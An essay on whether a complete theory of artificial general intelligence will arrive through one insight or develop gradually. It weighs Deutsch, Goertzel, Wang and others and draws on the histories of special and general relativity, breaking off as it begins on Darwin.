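# Will a complete theory of artificial general intelligence come from one insight, or grow through theory and experiment?

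## What would a complete theory of AGI be, and what about it could be sudden?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and solve problems across roughly the same range as humans. Researchers contrast it with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one kind of task, such as playing Go or labelling photographs. In the 1950s, the founders of AI research wanted to build machines with the capacity of a human mind. Some early projects, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, aimed directly at this goal, but none succeeded. Most researchers turned to separate tasks and mental functions. A small community later took up the original aim under the name AGI, holding a first workshop in 2006, starting conferences in 2008 and launching a journal in 2009.

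That community has proposed many theories and settled on none, which is why Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel (2012) used the plural "foundations" in the title *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and Goertzel, who founded the AGI conference series, give the field two goals. The engineering goal is to build practical systems with a high level of general intelligence. The scientific goal is to understand what general intelligence is and how it depends on a system's inner workings and surroundings. A complete theory of AGI would meet the scientific goal and make the engineering much easier. People disagree on how such a theory will arrive. Some expect a single insight, after which the rest follows easily. Others expect the theory to develop gradually, as researchers build machines, study them and revise their ideas. The dispute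 is hard to state while "complete" and "arrive" remain vague.

### Complete by whose definition?

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system never has all the time, memory or information its problems require, and it does the best it can with what it has while learning from experience. A machine that finds the right answer by checking every possibility may be very useful, but Wang points out that most people would not call it intelligent.

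Goertzel has long described intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he defended that wording, though with some doubts, against Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the capacity to use resources such as money or computing power efficiently, in many fields, to make the world match one's preferences.

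The word "efficient" makes a large difference between the two phrases, as Goertzel's own mathematics shows. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) first defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as its expected performance over a range of goals and environments, each weighted by a probability. It then defines an "efficient" version, which divides by the computing effort the agent spends on each goal. In an invented example, machine A reaches 90 per cent of its goals and spends 1,000 units of computation on each, while machine B reaches 60 per cent and spends 10. A is more intelligent on the plain measure, but after the division B is ahead by more than sixty to one (0.06 against 0.0009). A theorist who could prove which design scores highest on the plain measure would have completed the theory under the definition without "efficient", but might still know almost nothing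 about why B does so well with so little computation.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It goes a long way towards a complete theory if intelligence is expected performance, but it falls outside the subject if Wang is right.

The definitions also differ on goals. Muehlhauser treats an agent's goals and its ability to achieve them as logically independent, so anyone who knows a very capable machine's final goals can predict a good deal about what it will do. Wang thinks that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience and that its designer cannot fix them in advance. A theory of how such a system learns and forms new goals could be complete by Wang's standard without giving Muehlhauser the prediction he most wants. Wang also observes that whether "superintelligence" can exist depends on the definition of intelligence.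 If intelligence is a set of problems that a system can solve, machines can surpass humans and keep improving, and a complete theory has to account for that. If it is a set of principles, a machine that follows them fully has reached the highest level of intelligence, regardless of its speed.

Wang sorts the working definitions by what each requires a computer to share with a person: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, a list of mental functions, or general principles of rational action. He argues that these are different research goals and that progress towards one need not be progress towards another. Brain simulation is his best example. Engineers who copied a brain faithfully enough might get a thinking machine, but they would not have learned which of the brain's features are necessary for intelligence and which are accidents of human biology.

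More recent writing has not settled on one definition. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) requires AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, and mentions that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether the term still has any meaning. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026), Wang concludes that claims to have achieved AGI are only personal opinions as long as researchers share no measure of it.

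The question is still worth asking. Many sciences got good definitions of their main concepts late, as Wang concedes, and the boundaries of physics and chemistry formed gradually. But "complete" always needs to be defined when it is used. The missing insight, if there is one, may itself be a definition. Wang would judge such a definition partly by its fruitfulness, meaning how well it guides later research, and that takes time to find out.

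### What the theory would have to do

Whichever definition a theorist starts from, it seems fair to expect a complete theory of AGI to do four things: define general intelligence, explain what produces it in a system with limited resources, predict how a given design will behave, and guide the construction of new designs. Thermodynamics does all of this for engines. It defines heat and work, explains what limits the conversion of one into the other, and lets an engineer calculate the most work a design can yield and see what would improve it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked experts what comparable theories the designers of neural networks can use. It found several theories of AI, but that doesn't mean any one of them does all four things.

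AGI researchers have proposed similar tests. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, want a theory of general intelligence that explains both what psychologists observe in people and how engineers can construct a computer system. Wang (2012), in *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, gives three criteria that a theorist has to balance against one another: correctness (fitting what we know of human intelligence), concreteness (being specific about how to build a machine) and compactness (having a simple structure). Compactness makes the hope for one insight appealing, since one person might see a compact theory all at once. But a compact theory may not be concrete, because a principle that fits on a page may leave nearly every design decision open.

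Predicting behaviour may be the hardest requirement for a complete theory to meet, though Wang's three criteria don't include it by name. Builders need to know what a design can learn, with what resources, and where it will fail, but they don't need to predict every sentence it will produce. Knowing where it will fail matters even for a very good design, because generality has limits. Goertzel argues in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably impossible with realistic resources, so every real system will favour some goals and environments over others. A complete theory would let its users work out which ones before switching the machine on.

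Present theory covers parts of this. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, credits deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems) with a few theories that predict beyond the cases they came from. The best known are scaling laws, measured formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its computing budget. Researchers still cannot specify in advance when a network will stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in 2012 that no theorem identified the best way to reason about uncertain knowledge with very limited computing power. He was describing the mathematics of the time, and the gap he identified separates a theory of ideal reasoning from a theory of real machines.

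### Four dates

When people say that a theory arrived suddenly, or that it took a century, they often have different events in mind. For AGI it helps to keep four of them apart:

- the key idea, when somebody has the thought from which the theory starts;
- the finished theory, when somebody states it fully enough for others to derive predictions and test them;
- the confirmation, when the tests come out well enough to persuade people who did not think of the idea;
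- the first working system, when a machine with general intelligence runs.

Any one of these can be sudden while the others are slow. A researcher might have the key idea in an afternoon and then spend thirty years on the mathematics. Hundreds of people might accumulate partial results for decades before one of them finishes the theory in a few months. A decisive experiment can confirm a theory that has gone untested for a generation. One large training run might produce a working system even though its designers had no theory of why it would succeed.

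According to Wang, a typical AGI project has a theory in ordinary language, a model of that theory in symbols or mathematics, and a computer program that carries out the model. The key idea may need only ordinary language, but the later steps can take time. Others can seldom test the idea properly until somebody has written the model, and people discover what the idea left out as they write it.

A working system can come before the theory that explains it, and on Nguyen's account powerful though imperfect AI systems already have. He contrasts spaceflight and semiconductors, which grew out of physical theories already strong enough to support prediction, with modern AI, where capable systems came first and explanation still lags. In AI, he argues, testing and monitoring substitute for an understanding of the system. Medicine also gets reliable results from treatments whose mechanisms doctors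 only partly understand.

Confirmation is harder to date because it depends on the other dates. If a theory covers human as well as machine intelligence, psychologists could run some of its tests before any AGI exists. But Wang and colleagues think the straightforward test is to build an artifact according to the theory and see whether it produces the expected results. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, treats the computer as a platform for testing any theory of intelligence that has been stated concretely. If that is right, then even if the key idea comes all at once, researchers would have to do a good deal of building before anyone could know it was the right one.

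Building a successful machine would not prove the theory behind it either, because the builders may credit their favourite principle for a success that came from the data or the computing budget. Nguyen notes that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour of a neural network, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the behaviour.

### A sudden theory is not a sudden machine

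A separate debate concerns how fast a machine's abilities would grow once it exists. People usually discuss it in terms of a slow or hard "takeoff" and an "intelligence explosion", the idea that human-level machines would soon lead to machines far beyond that level, for instance by improving their own design. The two debates are independent, though both are about suddenness. A complete theory might come overnight and describe a machine that needs years of schooling. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel predicted that the finished version of OpenCog, his own AGI design, would have a childlike mind that people would have to teach much as parents teach children. Conversely, engineers with no complete theory might build a system that improves quickly for reasons they cannot explain.

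Goertzel expects theory and experiment to advance together, and he has also published an article arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable. These views are compatible, which is a good reason to keep the questions apart.

### Three views, and what depends on them

On the one-insight view, the main thing missing is a single new idea, and the theory would follow quickly once somebody had it. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for this view, and Goertzel has replied to him. On the co-development view, the theory will form in steps, as researchers use experiments on built systems to correct their ideas and use those ideas to choose the next experiments. Wang and Goertzel write that AGI, like all science and technology, relies on "a subtle interplay of theory and experiment". On the theory-first view, researchers should work out a theory of safe AGI before anyone builds advanced systems.

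The theory-first view is about what people should do, while the one-insight and co-development views are predictions about how knowledge will grow, so a person can hold the theory-first view along with either of the others. It fits better with the one-insight view, because an idea that can be found without large machines could well come before they are built.

The answer affects, among other things, how research should be funded. If a single idea is missing, a funder should back many independent thinkers with unusual starting points, which is cheap, and should not expect the idea to come from building larger machines. If theory and systems grow together, the funder should pay for machines and for people to study them closely, and should worry about theorists who have no contact with experiments.

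The two views also lead to different readings of forecasts. A company can use a scaling law to estimate the final error of a training run before paying for it, and a forecaster can extend the curve. But the curve can't be used to predict when someone will have a new idea. For someone who believes one insight is missing, smooth progress on the curves is therefore weak evidence that a complete theory is near, and decades without the insight are weak evidence that it is far off. Someone who holds the co-development view has more evidence to use, such as how many of current theory's predictions hold in new systems. On either view, a forecast of "AGI by 2035" is usually about the first working system and may carry no information about when the theory will be complete.

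The timing of a complete theory matters most for safety. If the theory can be finished early, researchers have a chance to learn how to make an AGI safe before one exists, and it makes sense to ask builders to wait. If theory can only mature through work on advanced systems, nobody can finish it first, and people will run the first AGI with partial knowledge, relying on testing and monitoring to cover the rest.

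## Could one idea be all that is missing?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case for the one-insight view in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form. Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in its sixty years, and that nobody could program an AGI any better than Alan Turing could have. He blamed false beliefs about what thinking is. He thought it plausible that, once researchers dropped those beliefs, "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough".

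### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer do everything a brain does, including think. The philosopher John Searle suggested that calling the mind a program is only a metaphor, like earlier comparisons with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch answers that universality follows from the known laws of physics.

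This part of the argument is fairly secure, but it is of little use for building an AGI. "Enough time and memory" leaves out the limits that Wang makes central to intelligence, and a proof that a program exists doesn't help anyone find it. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised this practical problem in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch agreed, and said that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, so somebody has to work out what the program should be.

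Deutsch then argues that nobody can define an AGI program by its behaviour. For most software, a programmer can say in advance which outputs are correct. Anyone can check a temperature converter, for example, against a table of Celsius and Fahrenheit values. Explaining dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, is different. Anyone who listed the acceptable explanations beforehand would already have thought of them, so a program that printed one would have created nothing new. In *Creative blocks*, the full *Aeon* essay, Deutsch concludes that the ability to create explanations differs in kind from everything else that programmers specify.

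In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch argues that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. He uses chess as an example, saying that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to a win or a draw. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a different game. A programmer who prevents such thoughts to make the machine better at chess also prevents it from being general.

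A fairly good objection to this is that people can test an answer without knowing it beforehand. For example, a program could check a proposed explanation of dark matter against the astronomical data. But there are far too many possible explanations to check one at a time, so the program would also need a way to tell which half-formed ideas deserve more work. The dispute is then about whether a builder can measure partial success. Deutsch agrees with Turing that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he thinks this won't help them make one.

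Deutsch thinks researchers lack an account of how people create new explanations. He borrows the outline of one from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that data can help only with the criticism. Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of calendar dates that began with "19" and feeling no surprise when they began with "20", because he understood how calendars work. The example is weaker than it looks, because a statistical learner that had seen only those dates would get the next century wrong, but one that had also read about arithmetic and history might well get it right.

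Deutsch's remark about Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, is harder to dismiss. He points out that the rule can choose among hypotheses or adjust them but cannot produce a new one. Hutter's AIXI avoids the difficulty by starting with every hypothesis that a computer could express, which is one reason it needs unlimited computing power. A real machine needs another source of hypotheses. Deutsch can fairly say that the rule doesn't supply them, but that doesn't mean a trained neural network can't.

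Deutsch therefore calls AGI a problem of philosophy rather than of computer science or brain research. He writes that without Popper's theory of knowledge, researchers cannot even begin to guess what the program has to do. In his view, researchers first have to accept a philosophy that most of them don't hold, and then somebody needs a further idea, which he expects to be "one of the best ideas ever".

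He bases his view that a single idea might be enough on genetics. Humans can create explanations and other apes cannot, he says, so the information needed for that ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that the answer "cannot be all that difficult".

I don't think that follows, and a comparison with software shows why.

A one-line correction can make a useless large program work, but the line does nothing without the rest of the program. Similarly, a small genetic change may have completed a mind that already had perception, memory and social learning, and someone starting from a bare computer would have to supply all of those too. Evolution also produced the change without any philosophy, which counts against Deutsch's claim that philosophical progress has to come first. When he considers evolving AGIs in a simulated world, he objects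 mainly on moral grounds, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering.

### A jump to universality

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) gives a second reason to expect a sudden advance. He argues that a small change can take some systems from a limited range to an unlimited one, which he calls a jump to universality. For example, some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols as the numbers get larger, while the ten digits we use now can express any whole number. In the dialogue with Pinker, he gave the example of washing machines, which once had custom electronics that could only run a washing machine. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one of those.

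*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the passages that apply this to minds. Deutsch guesses that every true AI will be a general-purpose explainer, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He expects it to arrive in one jump "starting from something much less powerful", and he doesn't count a chatbot's gradual improvement at imitating people as progress toward thought.

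He presents this as tentative. Creativity, consciousness and the other attributes of a person seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no plausible argument that anyone could achieve them separately, so he assumes for now that nobody can. But humans are a single case, and we understand them poorly. Some participants in the discussion object that every real brain and computer has finite memory, and that a big enough difference in memory may be a difference in kind. Another points out that someone could work through an enormous calculation with a notebook and still not understand the result.

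Pinker doubts that there is one thing to find. He sees intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems in some environments, and asks why "one magic algorithm" should cover them all when specialisation is so common in bodies and in technology. Deutsch replied with his example of the washing-machine chip. Pinker answered that nobody would want to run a modern video game on that chip, and Deutsch conceded that specialised hardware will always have its uses. Pinker's question is whether one program would be any good at everything a universal machine could be programmed to do.

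Even if Deutsch is right that what a system can do jumps once the last piece is in place, we can't infer from this how many pieces came before. People had counted and written numbers for thousands of years before anyone used the ten digits, so a sudden gain in range can come at the end of a long development. The jump might also not be visible at first. Deutsch believes that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years while their societies hardly changed, because they used their creativity to copy customs faithfully.

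Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, reports him saying that the field is "nowhere near achieving" AGI and that existing language models "are not the way to achieve it". By contrast, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, puts himself at "70 to 80% there" in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. If Deutsch is right, a figure like that measures how well the systems perform and is of little use for judging how far away AGI is.

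Deutsch has, however, accepted a result that would count against his view. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he appeared at an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model, "GPT-8", that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He still denies that anyone can test for AGI as they would test software, and he puts great weight on the system having chosen its own problem. But if a model developed from today's language models did what Altman described,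 Deutsch could hardly keep saying that they were the wrong approach.

### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel answered Deutsch in October 2012. He argued that people can build a thinking machine without first having a philosophy of thought, much as an artist can paint a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty. He thought progress had been slow because computers had been too weak, AGI had received very little funding, and it was hard to make many components work together.

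Goertzel's OpenCog design combines separate methods for functions such as perception, memory, language, reasoning and learning. Each may work well alone but fail when combined with the others, because the reasoning component needs information in a form that perception doesn't provide, or because learning changes a memory that the planner relied on. The difficulty also grows faster than the number of components. Six components form 15 pairs that might interfere with each other, and twelve form 66. On this account, there may be no missing idea, and the remaining work may be getting the many parts to function together, which nobody can do without building the system and watching it run.

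Hardware and funding have both grown enormously since then. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the money is going to the wrong method, calls the spending on AGI "literally a trillion dollar bet". The extra resources did produce machines with a much wider range of abilities, as we would expect from Goertzel's diagnosis. But more computing power helps many methods, so this progress is poor evidence for his design.

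Goertzel's third cause, the difficulty of integrating separate components, has held up less well. The leading systems grew out of large neural networks, in which one network learns language, programming and mathematics together, so nobody had to design a component for each and join them up. Engineers now surround these networks with search tools, memory stores and other programs, which has brought back some of the integration problem. But it came back after most of the gains in the range of tasks these systems could do, and Goertzel had expected it to obstruct those gains.

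Deutsch's forecast is harder to judge. Companies built these systems by the method he wanted programmers to drop, training a program to meet a testable objective, and they did so without needing Popper's philosophy. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions that a Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Deutsch can reply that none of this is AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right about that, almost no result short of the one he accepted from Altman could count against his view, but the success of language models can't support it either.

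In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed what was still missing: consistent performance, planning over long periods, learning after release, and "true creativity", by which he meant the ability to come up with the right questions and hypotheses. The last is very close to what Deutsch says is missing, but for Hassabis it is one item among several, and he expected AGI in five to eight years.

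The painting analogy has held up as a point about building AI, since capable systems did come before a theory of them. But a painter can make a hundred beautiful pictures without ever developing a theory of beauty, so the analogy gives no reason to think that building the machine would lead to a theory.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

In 2008, four years before that exchange, the bloggers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated a similar question about the future of AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser later ran, thought that a few deep insights into the architecture of a mind could make an enormous difference. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across many groups, as it does in most of the economy. They were arguing mainly about how fast a machine would outgrow its rivals,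 but the number of insights mattered because a team with one decisive idea could pull ahead of the others.

Later events fitted neither picture very well. In a conversation more than a decade after the debate, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that Yudkowsky had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant it as the route to human-level ability. But he admitted that he had made a mistake by concentrating on the most interesting way for Hanson to be wrong and missing a more boring one, in which engineers put 10,000 specialised chips to work on a problem and make progress.

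Yudkowsky counts this against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress. It also gives little support to the case for deep insight, since the progress depended so heavily on large amounts of computing power. Someone could count the rise of large neural networks as one idea, that scale works, or as the hundreds of technical improvements that let engineers reach that scale.

Ngo then suggested that if a revolution in AI had upset expectations since 2008, another might upset Yudkowsky's present beliefs, including his belief that any very capable AI will steer strongly towards its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible. But he rejected expecting a particular revolution with particular benefits, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball has come up 37. Ngo answered that even the prospect of an unspecified revolution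 should lower one's confidence in the present picture.

The history of AI gives good reason to expect surprises, and one of them could well be a new idea. But it gives no reason to expect that the idea will be about how people create explanations, or that there will be only one, as Deutsch claims. He needs separate evidence for each claim. He has Popper's philosophy for the first and mostly the argument from DNA for the second.

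### A short program can still be hard to find

Yudkowsky holds a version of the view that the secret of intelligence is small. He told Ngo that the human brain is large "but the coherence in it is simple", and that the idea explaining why a big thing works is much smaller than the thing itself. We can roughly check this against the size of the human genome.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Charles Simon, a software developer, puts it at 750 megabytes in INFORMS's *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023). He guesses that between 1 and 10 per cent of that might define the neocortex, the part of the brain he says people think with. At the lower figure, a complete AGI program might be only 7.5 megabytes, which a research team could write in a few years if its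 members knew what to write.

Simon stresses that nobody knows the real percentage, and there are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. A genome works inside a living cell, whose chemistry does much of the construction, and a programmer might have to write code for that work too. The genome also describes only the brain's starting structure, so everything a physicist learns after birth comes on top of the 775 megabytes. The estimate therefore measures the size of a program that can learn, before it has learned anything. Language models are similar in that the code that defines and trains one is short, while the numbers produced by training fill many gigabytes.

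A 7.5-megabyte program is also much larger than one idea. As plain text, it would be well over a million words, or about a dozen novels. The true figure could be far smaller, and a single principle might generate most of the program, but the genome gives no evidence of that. It does show that the design of a mind can be compact by the standards of modern software.

Compact things can also be extremely hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a line or two of text. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^1000 such programs, or about 10^301. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10^265. The number of possible 7.5-megabyte programs has about 18 million digits.

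Nobody would search blindly. Evolution kept small changes that helped animals survive, and engineers train a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its error. Both methods work because some incomplete solutions are better than others. How hard it is to find a short program depends largely on whether there are useful steps along the way.

This is a problem for Deutsch. His argument from DNA suggests that the answer is short, but he also denies that better imitation brings a machine closer to thought, or that a testable objective can guide builders. If he is right, builders lose the usual signs of progress. He would presumably answer that they can rely on understanding instead, since a person who understands a problem can reject nearly all the wrong answers without trying them. That is a reasonable account of how people arrive at great ideas, though Deutsch calls AGI very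 hard and sees no sign that it is imminent.

Finding the program would not complete the theory either, if a complete theory must predict what a design will do. Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. Someone who found the one missing idea might be able to explain what thinking is and still have to run the AGI to learn how it behaves.

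Simon accepts that the program may be short but still expects AGI to emerge gradually, because companies will sell each advance as they make it. A better model of the physical world would improve robots and self-driving cars, and better language skills would improve digital assistants. Systems will pass human ability in some areas while they lag in others, and he thinks people may argue for a decade over whether AGI has arrived. The market can also hold back the deeper work. Carmakers whose vision software isn't safe enough can solve the problem by adding radar and lidar, without improving the software.

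Somebody might still discover the short core suddenly after years of gradual improvement in products, perhaps by working out what the successful products have in common. Simon doesn't seem to expect a single discovery, since he writes that the field is waiting for "the insights needed to make it work".

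## Did the theories famous for sudden insight arrive suddenly?

Deutsch expects the idea missing from AGI research to be one of the best anyone has ever had. Relativity, natural selection, the double helix of DNA and the mathematical theories of computation and information are famous ideas of that rank, and all are reputed to have come suddenly to one or two people. Because they are about the most favourable cases anyone could pick for the one-insight view, they can't be used to estimate how often theories arrive this way, only to see how sudden a theory can be and how much other work it needed first.

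Stories of discovery tend to get shorter as people retell them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote an essay in which an idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus. When the psychologist Howard Gruber asked historians, psychologists and mathematicians what they remembered of the essay, almost all of them remembered the bus. But Poincaré's account runs to two and a half pages, and Gruber divides it into seven episodes spread over several months (Gruber and Bödeker, *Creativity, Psychology and the History of Science*, 2005). Historians who work from notebooks, letters and drafts are therefore a better guide than anecdotes, including the discoverers' own.

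### Special relativity

Albert Einstein finished his paper on special relativity in June 1905. In a 1922 lecture, he said he had spent almost a year on the problem without progress before he took it to his friend Michele Besso. After they talked it through, he suddenly saw the answer, and he finished the theory in another five weeks.

The problem was much older than that conversation. Physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism gave light one fixed speed through it. Since the Earth moves, careful experiments should have detected an ether wind blowing past it. They found no such wind, including a very sensitive experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and an electrical one by Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble in 1903.

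John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, has reconstructed Einstein's route to special relativity. In his online course *Einstein for Everyone*, he writes that the discovery "was not momentary" and that Einstein himself counted seven or more years of work. Einstein was especially bothered by a simple case in Maxwell's theory, in which a magnet at rest in the ether has only a magnetic field, while a moving magnet also has an electric field. That electric field should drive a current through a wire travelling with the magnet, but the wire's motion through the magnetic field produces an opposite current that cancels it. No instrument can therefore detect the difference the theory describes between the resting magnet and the moving one. Einstein concluded that only relative motion matters, which physicists call the principle of relativity.

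This made the speed of light a puzzle, because someone who chases a light beam ought to see it slow down. Einstein first tried to give up the fixed speed by working on an "emission theory", in which light picks up the speed of its source, like a ball thrown from a moving car. He found many faults in the theory and dropped it. The physicist Walther Ritz published essentially the same theory in 1908.

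After talking to Besso, Einstein saw that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time. Suppose clocks stand at the left and right ends of a platform, and each sends out a flash when it ticks. Someone at the midpoint receives both flashes together and concludes that the clocks ticked together. A second observer sees the platform moving to the right. To this observer, the person at the midpoint is moving away from where the left-hand flash started and towards where the right-hand one started, so the left-hand flash has further to go. If both flashes travel at the same speed and still arrive together, the left-hand clock must have ticked first. Once simultaneity depends on the observer, everyone can measure the same speed for light.

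Norton (2003), in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, argues that Einstein needed earlier physics as well as careful thought about the word "simultaneous". The argument about the platform works only if light travels at one speed for every observer, and physicists had reason to believe that only because of nineteenth-century work on electricity. Without that work, a careful analysis of clocks would have given Newton's answer. Einstein credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him give up absolute time, which is some support for Deutsch's view that philosophy can be what holds a science back, although philosophy helped at the last step, after work in physics had revealed the conflict.

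Others were close to special relativity before Einstein. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had been publishing most of the necessary equations since 1895, and both he and Poincaré already used some of the theory's main ideas. Lorentz treated the odd times and lengths in his equations as devices for solving problems about moving charges. Einstein saw that they applied to everything, because they came from space and time themselves. Norton thinks the theory could not have appeared before this work on electricity and was inevitable after it.

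There is little evidence of Einstein's private thinking. The story about Besso comes from notes that a listener took in Japanese 17 years later. In *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics prior to 1905*, Norton (2004) finds that older optical results mattered to Einstein and that the famous Michelson–Morley experiment played no memorable part. He also warns against crediting Einstein's persistence with "mystical prescience", since a stubborn physicist with a wrong principle would have looked much the same in 1904.

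### General relativity

Historians know far more about Einstein's theory of gravity, because he left notebooks, letters and published mistakes. He had the key idea in 1907. A person in free fall feels no weight, and a person in an accelerating box feels pressed to the floor as if by gravity, so Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. It took him eight years to turn this into a finished theory.

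Einstein needed a mathematics of curved space and time, which he didn't know. In July 1912 he rejoined a former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, in Zurich. *Arch and scaffold* (2015), by the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn, describes the notebook from this collaboration. On one page Einstein wrote down an expression from Grossmann's geometry and labelled it the probable gravitation tensor, meaning the quantity that should go into his equations. He gave it up because he couldn't make it fit his physical requirements, such as agreeing with Newton's law where gravity is weak, and didn't publish it until November 1915. Part of the trouble was that he treated a choice of coordinates as a fixed part of the theory, whereas physicists now change coordinates to suit the problem.

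In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, now called the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Its equations were wrong. Einstein and Besso tested it on Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slowly from orbit to orbit. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century, but astronomers could not explain about 43 more, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein and Besso's first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. The formula squares that mass, so their answer was a hundred times too large, and the theory's correct prediction was 18.

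Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, point out that a follower of Popper's rules should then have declared the theory false. Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and continued working on the theory for more than two years. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable because something else might have accounted for the rest, although Einstein and Besso had looked for it and found nothing. Deutsch believes that AGI research can't start without Popper's philosophy. Einstein's behaviour suggests that even a superb theorist may need to keep a false theory for a while because he can learn from it.

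In September 1915 Einstein found that his equations for general relativity failed for a rotating observer, a case he had thought they covered. In October he found a mistake in his argument that no other equations were possible. He then sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The paper of 18 November accounted for Mercury's full anomalous precession of 43 arcseconds per century, and the paper of 25 November gave the final equations. The change he made in that last week didn't affect the result for Mercury, so he had this early confirmation of general relativity a week before he finished the theory.

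To others, this looked astonishingly fast. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician who was working on the same problem, congratulated Einstein and wished he could calculate as fast. Einstein didn't mention that he had done a very similar calculation two years earlier. Hilbert presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's final paper, and for a long time he seemed to have got there first. But page proofs found in the 1990s show that Hilbert's theory still had a restriction like the one in Einstein's 1913 theory.

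Einstein later insisted that he could have found the equations of general relativity only through a purely formal mathematical principle. Janssen and Renn call this highly misleading. In their reconstruction, he replaced one definition in the 1913 theory and kept most of the surrounding structure to support the new equations. They admit that nobody can prove whether the physics or the mathematics led him back to the right expression, but he needed both to trust it.

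General relativity is good evidence that a person can reach a deep theory mostly by thinking. Einstein built no apparatus, and astronomers had already known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century. He wrote in 1952 that the equations would have convinced him even without any of the three classic tests, though most other people waited for the eclipse measurements of 1919. The one-insight view usually also claims that such thinking is fast, and general relativity is poor evidence for that.

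### Natural selection

Charles Darwin started work on the origin of species in 1837, back in England, and filled a series of notebooks with attempts at a theory. *Mind the gap* (van Wyhe, 2007) recounts how the historian Frank Sulloway showed in the early 1980s that Darwin didn't understand evolution on seeing the finches of the Galápagos Islands in 1835, as a popular story claims.

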